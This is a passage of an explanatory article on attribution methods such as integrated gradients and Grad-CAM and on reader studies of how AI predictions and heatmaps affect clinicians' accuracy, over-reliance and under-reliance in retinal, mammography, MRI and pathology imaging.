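If a black image scores about 0 for "moderate" and the photograph scores 0.9, the pixels' attributions add up to about 0.9, though some may be negative. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Because of completeness, we can check whether it used enough steps by comparing the attributions' total with the difference between the two scores.

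Completeness fixes the total but not how the method divides it between pixels. Suppose a model sees two pixels and its score is the smaller of their values. The baseline is (0, 0) and the photograph is (1, 3), so the score rises from 0 to 1. The first pixel is smaller throughout the fade, so integrated gradients gives it 1 and the second pixel 0. Shapley-Shubik, a method economists developed for sharing costs, gives each pixel 0.5. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". They argued, however, that their method was the only one of its family to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of conditions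 that uniquely identify the method.

The choice of baseline also affects what a physician sees. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much it matters to the model, because it matches the baseline. On one retinal photograph in the 2017 paper, the attributions clustered on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggested that the network was relying on the lesions' boundaries.

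Displaying attribution scores as a heatmap can lose much of the information. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) worked with images of about a million pixels. Roughly 150,000 pixels had to be visible to account for 80% of the attribution, but a plain heatmap showed only about 500. On a retina with severe disease, the plain heatmap omitted many microaneurysms and haemorrhages. A reader who took the uncoloured areas to be healthy could make an omission error by missing lesions that the model had used.

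To make weaker attributions visible, the researchers used clipping, which draws every attribution above a cut-off at the same brightness. Two ophthalmologists compared an image with and without clipping and preferred the clipped version. The paper also applies the terms "misuse" and "disuse" to heatmaps. Physicians may start to ignore a cluttered heatmap, which is disuse. A heatmap tidied to show only features physicians already consider important could lead to misuse, because it would confirm their expectations and hide cases where the model had relied on other features.

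### What happened to accuracy, confidence and time

Both kinds of assistance raised sensitivity for moderate or worse disease, and most of the gain came with the prediction. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Unaided | Prediction-only | Prediction plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
| Specificity | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

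Readers were also more accurate on the five-step scale with predictions than without them (P < 0.001). Predictions with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without retinopathy (P = 0.006). Sayres and colleagues conclude that, for most cases, predictions with heatmaps were only as effective as predictions alone.

One possible reason for the drop in accuracy for healthy patients is that a heatmap nearly always colours something. The simplest way to draw one gives full brightness to the largest attribution in each image, however small it is. On a healthy retina, a reader could mistake the brightest patch for a sign of disease. The published abstract doesn't report a test of this explanation or the size of the drop. Some of the grading errors wouldn't lower specificity, since a reader who calls a healthy retina "mild" still makes the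 right decision about referral.

*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2020 review, reports this result imprecisely. It attributes the loss of accuracy in healthy patients to model assistance in general and says that heatmaps improved on predictions alone. The system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) uses a more sensible design, in which marks derived from integrated gradients appear only when the prediction is positive. This keeps marks off retinas the model correctly classifies as healthy, but when it wrongly classifies a healthy retina as diseased, the physician still sees both the wrong prediction and marks that seem to support it.

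Readers became more confident with assistance but took longer. Grading times fell in every condition over the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps, so part of the delay was probably due to unfamiliarity. Nale (2018), reporting from a conference on an earlier version of the study with nine readers, puts the extra time at 10 to 30 seconds per image, or about three to eight hours per 1,000 images.

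### Detections and false referrals per 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes come for screening and 10%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, have moderate or worse retinopathy. Then 100 people need a referral and 900 do not.

| Per 1,000 patients | Unaided | Prediction-only | Prediction plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients referred | 79.4 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Diseased patients missed | 20.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
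| Healthy or mild patients referred | 30.6 | 35.1 | 40.5 |

Showing the prediction adds about 8 detections and 4 to 5 false referrals, or about half a false referral per extra detection. Adding the heatmap brings about 1 more detection and 5 more false referrals, or between four and five per extra detection. A screening programme might still accept the heatmap's extra false referrals, because missed disease can lead to loss of sight and a false referral usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment.

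The number of false referrals per added detection depends heavily on prevalence. If only 2% of patients had moderate or worse disease, the prediction would add between one and two detections and about 5 false referrals per 1,000 patients. The heatmap would add roughly one more detection and about 24 more false referrals for every 4,000 patients.

The confidence intervals leave these differences uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the three conditions as independent suggests that the prediction adds between 1 and 16 detections and changes false referrals by between 4 fewer and 13 more. Adding the heatmap changes detections by between 3 fewer and 6 more, and false referrals by between 3 fewer and 13 more. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because the same ten readers worked in all three conditions. The study gives fairly good evidence that predictions help readers find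 disease, but very little that heatmaps help them find more.

Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* quotes the authors as having shown that assistance can help specialists by "increasing sensitivity without decreasing specificity". Across all ten readers, that is reasonable for the prediction alone, where specificity fell by half a point. It is harder to accept for the heatmap condition, where specificity was 1.1 points lower than unaided, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 2.1 points by the same rough calculation. A 1.1-point fall would mean about 10 more false referrals per 1,000 patients.

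A reader can raise sensitivity in two ways. She can get better at telling diseased retinas from healthy ones, or she can simply become readier to call disease. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The averages above give a d′ of 2.65 for unaided reading and 2.91 with the prediction, with or without the heatmap. The prediction seems to have improved the readers' discrimination. The extra detections with the heatmap seem to come from a lower threshold for calling disease, which would also explain the extra false referrals. The calculation uses averages across readers and assumes bell-shaped distributions, so it can't rule out a small real benefit from the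 heatmap.

### Did the readers rely on the model too much?

Sayres and colleagues set out to study over-reliance and under-reliance, but the results in their abstract are averages over all images. The abstract doesn't report readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, or how often their grades matched the model's. Without those figures, the higher accuracy and confidence do not rule out over-reliance.

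The results differed by experience. The general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the model when unaided and matched it with assistance. The retina specialists were about as accurate as the model when unaided and more accurate than it with assistance.

A reader who copied every prediction would score the same as the model, so the general ophthalmologists' result is consistent with heavy copying but doesn't prove it. If the model graded 80 of 100 images correctly, a reader who corrected six of its mistakes but changed six of its correct grades to wrong ones would also score 80. Copying can't explain the specialists' result, because a reader can beat the model only by correctly grading some images where its top grade is wrong. It is unknown how often the specialists also accepted the model's mistakes. With only four or five people in each group, one unusual reader could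 account for much of the difference between the groups.

The confidence interval for sensitivity was 14.2 points wide when readers worked unaided and 4.8 points wide when they saw the prediction. If the width mainly reflects variation between readers, the prediction made the ten readers' sensitivities much more similar, which would also happen if they were copying it.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier version of the experiment, with nine readers and 1,804 images. Its figures are not interchangeable with the published ones, but they include accuracy on the five-step scale for images with disease. The model gave the exact grade for 57.5% of those images. Readers did so for 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with the prediction, and 61.5% with the heatmap as well, each with a margin of about 5.5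 points. With the prediction alone, readers were almost exactly as accurate as the model. The heatmap helped further on certain images, such as those of poor quality, those with uncertain predictions, and those with laser treatment scars, which readers often missed. Using heatmaps for such images seems sensible, although researchers who examine many subgroups will usually find a few with an apparent benefit.

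### A model with the explanation built in

Integrated gradients explains a network's prediction after it has been made. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a network whose explanation is part of the calculation. It divides the photograph into overlapping squares of 33 by 33 pixels, scores each one separately for signs of retinopathy, and averages the scores to make its prediction. The map of scores therefore shows what went into the result. In a test on annotated images, 94% of the regions the network marked contained lesions, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation, a conventional after-the-fact method. Integrated gradients also did much worse than the new network.

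Six ophthalmologists graded photographs for any retinopathy, including mild cases. Each of the three tasks used 60 images, divided equally between no disease, mild disease and moderate disease. Some images came with no assistance, some with the model's prediction and its confidence, and some with those plus up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious regions. The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them.

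| Share of readings correct | Unaided | Prediction-only | Prediction plus boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| No disease | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease (by subtraction) | 78% | 82% | 81% |

Again, most of the improvement came with the prediction. Overall d′ was about 0.5 unaided, 1.6 with the prediction and 1.65 with the prediction plus boxes. Much as in the Google study, adding boxes helped readers find mild disease and made them slightly worse on healthy eyes, though neither change was statistically significant in this study. Since the boxes barely changed d′, they again mostly shifted the threshold for calling disease.

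The effects on time and confidence were different. Djoumessi's readers took 15.2 seconds per image unaided, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes, and their confidence barely changed. A few boxes may be quicker to check than a heatmap spread over the whole retina. But the methods section doesn't mention a randomised task order or a break between tasks. If everyone did the box task last, practice may explain some of the speed.

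Without assistance, experienced ophthalmologists graded 61.1% of the images correctly. Answering "disease" every time would have scored 66.7%, because two thirds of the images showed retinopathy. The ophthalmologists called 43% of the retinas labelled healthy diseased. The images were difficult, but the labels may also have contributed to the low score. Two clinicians examined 30 images that were labelled healthy but that the model had confidently called diseased, and they typically found microaneurysms or other abnormalities, though too few or too mild for a diagnosis. As in Baltay's knee X-ray study, the training and test labels came from the same dataset, so some of the readers' improvement may have been a shift towards that dataset's way of labelling borderline eyes.

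Djoumessi and colleagues also split their results by whether the model was right. Correct predictions improved accuracy, while wrong ones had no statistically significant effect. They conclude that the model's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because the model was wrong on only 15 images per task, which gives 90 readings per condition. A study of that size would have missed a real 10-point fall in accuracy about three times in four. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper and may have been unusually aware of what the model could get wrong.

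### Other retinal studies from 2025 and 2026

In a larger experiment, *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues, 2025), 45 ophthalmologists judged whether 120 retinal photographs showed no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. At least a week later, they judged the same photographs with grades from a made-up AI system, 30% of which were deliberately wrong, always by one step. The reference standard was a separate test of each patient's field of vision, so it did not depend on a grading panel or a model.

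Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%. Trainees were right 66.5% of the time when the AI was right and 41.5% of the time when it was wrong. For experts, the figures were 62.3% and 52.7%.

The trainees' reported improvement implies that they scored only about 45% unaided. If the wrong grades fell on images of average difficulty, right advice raised the trainees' accuracy by about 22 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 3, so most of the 25-point gap came from the benefit of right advice. Experts gained about 11 points from right advice and lost nothing measurable from wrong advice. Across all 45 readers, accuracy under wrong advice did not differ significantly from accuracy on first reading. However, everyone did the aided round second, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

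Another 2025 study, *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, counted the readings that got worse with AI support as well as those that improved. Four physicians from outside ophthalmology read retinal images before and after getting the support, and their mean accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%. They improved 751 readings and worsened 189, a ratio of about four to one. Some of the 189 may have got worse because the physicians reconsidered on their own, not because the AI gave bad advice.

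The effect of training on how much readers gain from assistance seems to vary between studies. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review from August 2026, describes a retinopathy study in which assistance raised accuracy from 79.9% to 85.7% for primary care physicians and from about 81% to 88% for ophthalmology trainees and specialists. The better-trained group in that study gained at least as much as the primary care physicians, whereas in Kashiwagi's experiment the trainees gained more.

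Few of the newer studies isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence* (January 2026), ophthalmologists predicted whether a form of macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, would return. They read the scans in five sessions with a day's break between them, and saw the model's risk score and heatmap together, only in the last session. Any improvement in that session could come from the score, the heatmap or having studied the same patients four times before.

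The reader study in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) is better suited to measuring reliance, because its 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed each of 154 cases before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answers. But the researchers excluded poor-quality images and patients with more than one eye disease, which removed many of the cases where a physician might most want a second opinion. They also asked the ophthalmologists to rate how useful each part of the assistance was, which measures their preferences rather than improvements in their accuracy.

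Testing every combination of outputs on physicians would take a very large number of readings, so *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used language models, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in place of clinicians. It gave them correct or incorrect retinopathy predictions, along with various claims about how accurate those predictions were. This is easier than testing every display on physicians and can help choose which to try on them first, but an ophthalmologist may not respond to a wrong prediction as a language model does.

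## Experiments in which the model's prediction is wrong

The Google study's averages don't show how well its readers did when the model was wrong. Other researchers have tested this directly, using either a real system's mistakes or invented ones.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

R2 ImageChecker was an early computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. A British trial had already tested it with 50 readers, but the program missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking either nothing or the wrong place.

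To hide the change from the readers, the researchers kept the number of cases, the number of correctly marked cancers and the share of healthy cases without prompts close to those in the trial. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial then read the new cases with prompts. On average, they recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests.

To check whether the unmarked cancers were simply hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without the prompts. These readers found significantly more of the cancers than those with prompts, and the difference was largest for cancers the program had failed to mark. The software seems to have caused omission errors, even though the readers who used it had been told to study the films as usual before looking at the prompts.

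The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the first one's results. The group with prompts included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so it is unlikely to have performed worse because its readers were less qualified.

These readers also had an understandable reason to trust the prompts. The program had missed about three in ten cancers in the earlier trial, and nobody had told them that it now missed two in three.

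### A wrong category from a supposed AI system

Newer systems often suggest a rating for the whole image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

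The inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the model's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

It is tempting to call this a fall of 60 points for the inexperienced group, but the two percentages come from different mammograms, and nobody read any of the mammograms without a suggestion. Part of the gap is also the benefit of right advice. A simple model gives a rough idea of how the gap divides. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion in a share c of cases and otherwise gives her own answer, which is right with probability a. Then:

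accuracy with a right suggestion = c + (1 − c) × a

accuracy with a wrong suggestion = (1 − c) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c, and a follows from that.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied copying (c) | Implied own accuracy (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
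| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

On a set where 30% of the suggestions are wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% with the system and, by this model, 49% without it. The very experienced would score about the same either way. So the system may have improved the overall accuracy of the radiologists it misled most often. The calculation assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, and that radiologists copied as readily when they felt sure as when they were guessing. If those mammograms were harder, the true copying rates are lower.

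The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their mean bias score for such suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a screening programme, following these suggestions would lead to more unnecessary tests.

Physicians who change an answer after seeing a model's output may not always be copying it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their BI-RADS category or their confidence after seeing an AI system's output. Their reasons for changing the category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was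 trust in the AI.

### The same scan with and without a false alarm

Comparing readings of the same finding with and without the AI's mark removes the problem of unequal cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial AI program, in a cross-over design with at least four weeks between sessions. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

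At the sites where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was none in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 for three specialist neuroradiologists.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, or about 11 more detections in 36 readings of real aneurysms. But they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms instead of 9, which is 12 more unnecessary scans. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms at about 2%, and at that rate there would be many more false alarms for each aneurysm found.

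Several features of the experiment encouraged readers to go along with the AI. They first saw five examples in which it was correct, and they were told to look at its marks before the original images. Some researchers propose the opposite order as a remedy for automation bias. Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it, so a follow-up recommendation that agrees with the AI doesn't prove that the radiologist believed the finding was real.

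### The same advice with two different labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians follow advice as readily when they think it comes from a human colleague as when they think it comes from an AI system. The study gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the advice was inaccurate on two randomly chosen cases and accurate on the other six, so the cases with inaccurate advice were not systematically harder or easier than the rest.

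Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labeled as coming from an AI system, but the label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Physicians' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they use it.

If people defer to a human adviser as readily as to an AI system, some of what researchers measure as automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, or anchoring on the first diagnosis they see. Gaube et al. point out that physicians usually look at a case before asking a colleague for advice, whereas in this experiment the advice arrived with the image. No participant worked without advice, so the experiment did not measure how much the advice helped or hurt overall.

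The gap in physicians' accuracy between right and wrong advice was especially large on two X-rays where the disease lay in a well-known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A physician who forgets to check these places has no evidence of her own to weigh against the advice.

Gaube and colleagues also classed individual physicians as susceptible if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. By this definition, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while 28% and 17% got every such case right. Gaube and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some physicians are consistently susceptible, but each physician had only two cases with wrong advice. The percentages imply that radiologists were right on about half of those cases. If every radiologist had an even chance of being right on each case, about a quarter would get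 both wrong and a quarter would get both right. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives 39% and 14%. The observed figures are only slightly more extreme, so they provide little evidence of two different types of physician. This may also be why none of the traits the researchers measured, including experience, predicted who was susceptible.

### Missed cancers and false alarms in the Nottingham study

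In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI in 2024 and 2025. Six weeks after the first reading, each read the same cases with Lunit, a current commercial system that marks regions and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 100. The set included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed and 14 healthy cases on which it had raised false alarms. It was right about the other 26 cancers and 6 healthy cases.

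The AI's wrong advice apparently did serious harm on the cancers it missed, where median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the AI's false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong advice seems to have helped somewhat in those cases.

The contrast is easier to understand once we see that readers recalled fewer women from both groups in the second round, which is worse for women with cancer but better for healthy women. Recall fell from 71% to 39% among the women with missed cancers, and from 79% to 61% among the healthy women with false alarms.

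The difference may arise because an experienced reader can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. This would explain why false alarms did no harm, but not why specificity went up.

The scores may explain the rise. The software marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall in this case without the AI, but only two did with it. The readers may well have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. If so, some of the study's "false alarms" were fairly good evidence that the suspicious-looking area was probably harmless.

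The mix of cases probably contributed too. Two thirds of the women in the set had cancer, compared with well under 1 in 50 in ordinary screening, and readers who notice so much disease tend to recall more people. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish reader study that also used a set with many cancers, similarly found that AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Without AI, its readers had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening assessments. If the Nottingham readers also recalled more women than usual in the first round, part of the fall from 71% came from the AI moving them back towards their normal recall rate. This still harms the women whose cancers are missed, but in a real clinic the drop would start from a lower level.

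A more basic problem is that everyone read without the AI first and with it second. If readers became stricter about whom to recall in the second round, sensitivity on the missed cancers would fall and specificity on the false alarms would rise, as they did. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly could help test this explanation, because stricter readers would recall fewer of those women too, while readers who follow the AI should recall more. The conference abstract gives no figure for these cancers.

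The eye-tracking results are some evidence against a pure order effect. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding no such changes when the AI was right. If people generally read differently the second time, the changes should have appeared in those cases too.

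Taib and colleagues suggest that when the AI failed to mark the right area, readers searched less and so overlooked the cancer. But the differences in search are very small to explain this, since 0.03 fewer fixations per second comes to about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading. Readers may instead have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how often readers' eyes landed on the cancers they failed to report.

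A shift of attention can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Looking mainly where the AI points saves effort when it points at the cancer, but could cause omission errors when the cancer is somewhere else.

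The effect of a 32-point loss depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. It missed 14 of 40 in this set, by design. If a system missed one cancer in ten, the same loss would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the cancers it marked would offset it. The researchers urge manufacturers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would catch more cancers only by adding marks, so reducing misses without adding marks requires a better model.

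In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worried that radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. Alberdi's readers had been in a similar position 20 years earlier.

### How far pathologists moved towards the prediction

Mammogram readers mostly choose between recall and no recall, but the pathologists in the 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues estimated tumour-cell percentages, which can also show partial movement towards a wrong prediction. The 7% automation bias rate comes from 38 of 560 aided readings. In 29 others, pathologists corrected a wrong answer after a right prediction, so by that count the model did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the pathologists had unlimited time. Many estimates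 improved without crossing the 25% threshold, and a few crossed to the wrong side.

Half of the readings had a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally common with and without it, with 19 in each half. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few readings and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the pathologists relied more on the model under the countdown. Their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the prediction and 1 means adopting it.

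Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by fitting an equation, which gave the pathologist's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the model's prediction 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

The 0.44 probably overstates the model's influence. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% when the true figure is 35% and the model predicts 38%. If she looks again two weeks later without help, her new estimate may well be closer to 35% because her first was unusually low. It will then also be closer to the model's prediction, which she has never seen. An equation fitted to many such pairs would give the prediction some weight even with no anchoring. The rise under time pressure is harder to explain this way, although hurried first estimates are noisier and would exaggerate the model's apparent influence more. The pathologists also saw example images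 and the cells the model had detected, so the experiment measures their response to the whole display.

### When physicians give good advice too little weight

Rosbach and colleagues also observed that their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the predictions were right. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies call such reluctance algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Rejecting output that would have helped is called disuse.

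In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not consistently do so. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two.

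An example shows how the mistakes work. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI then gives a high score, and such scores are six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the score is entirely new evidence, she should multiply her odds by six:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^w

Here w is the weight she gives the evidence, and the proper weight is 1. With that weight, her odds of pneumonia become 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a 60% chance. With half that weight (w = 0.5), the odds are about 0.61, a 38% chance. If she reports pneumonia only when she thinks it more likely than not, she will leave it out when she gives the evidence half weight.

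But suppose the high score comes mainly from a faint shadow that she had already counted in her 20%. The score then adds less information, and perhaps she should only double her odds, which gives a 33% chance. Multiplying by six would count the shadow twice. The two mistakes have opposite effects, so a radiologist who makes both could end up too trusting, too sceptical or, by luck, about right.

This finding is consistent with Dratsch's, because even a radiologist who weighs all the evidence perfectly will make some commission errors. In the example, her estimate should be 60%, and four in ten such patients will not have pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

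Sánchez describes a similar gap outside imaging. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would probably have done better if they had adopted its answers, but the trial did not measure why they scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked poor questions.

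### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Dratsch and Kim both found that the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. Rosbach found a similar pattern. Reliance on the model fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), which implies a difference of about 0.18 between the most junior and most senior groups. However, only two of Rosbach's 28 participants had less than five years' experience, and Kim had only three readers at each level. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that in a mammography study from Milan, explanations helped less experienced readers more than experienced ones.

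The Nottingham readers, however, had many years of experience and still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original ImageChecker trial, in which 50 readers had read every case both with and without prompts, and the prompts had made no significant difference on average. They ranked the readers by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured without prompts, and ranked the cancers by how many unaided readers had missed them. Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. On the 15 harder cancers, most of which the software had not marked correctly, prompts lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 percentage points.

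That loss amounts to 13 readings out of 90. The researchers also chose the cutoffs after looking at the data, and they identified the best readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. A reader who was lucky in that round would probably do worse in the other one, with or without prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because the readers' ranking was not significantly related to their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

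These findings may differ because the AI made different kinds of mistake. Inexperienced readers stood out in Dratsch's study for following suggestions that were too high, and in Kim's for accepting false alarms. A specialist can check a marked blood vessel and recognise a harmless loop, which a first-year resident may not be able to do. In the Nottingham study and the ImageChecker data, the software had mostly failed to mark a cancer, and knowing what a cancer looks like helps less when the reader has stopped looking for one. Experience may therefore protect against commission errors much better than against omission errors. No experiment described here has tested this directly by giving novices and experts both kinds of mistake.

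Specialists lose less accuracy than non-specialists when the AI is wrong, but they don't necessarily benefit more from it overall, because they have less to gain when it is right.

*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how AI predictions affected 140 radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and radiologists who performed worse unaided did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors mattered much more, as inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on about half of the individual findings. These results offer little support for giving the software only to junior radiologists in the expectation that they would gain the most.

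## Experiments that add a heatmap or other visual explanation

Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category with no explanation for it. A heatmap might have helped them by giving them a reason to reject the suggestion if it highlighted harmless tissue. But if it highlighted a plausible area, it could also have made a wrong suggestion look better founded. Researchers have tested both possibilities on mammograms, X-rays and brain scans, often with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM.

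### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, which classify an image by sliding small filters over it, layer after layer. The last layer of filters produces coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where one pattern appears and how strongly. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells.

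To explain a diagnosis, the computer calculates how fast the score for that diagnosis would change if each cell of a feature map became slightly more active. The average over all the cells becomes that map's weight. The computer then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces any negative total with zero. With y for the score and Aᵏᵢⱼ for the value of map k in cell (i, j):

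weight αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap in cell (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The last step is to stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

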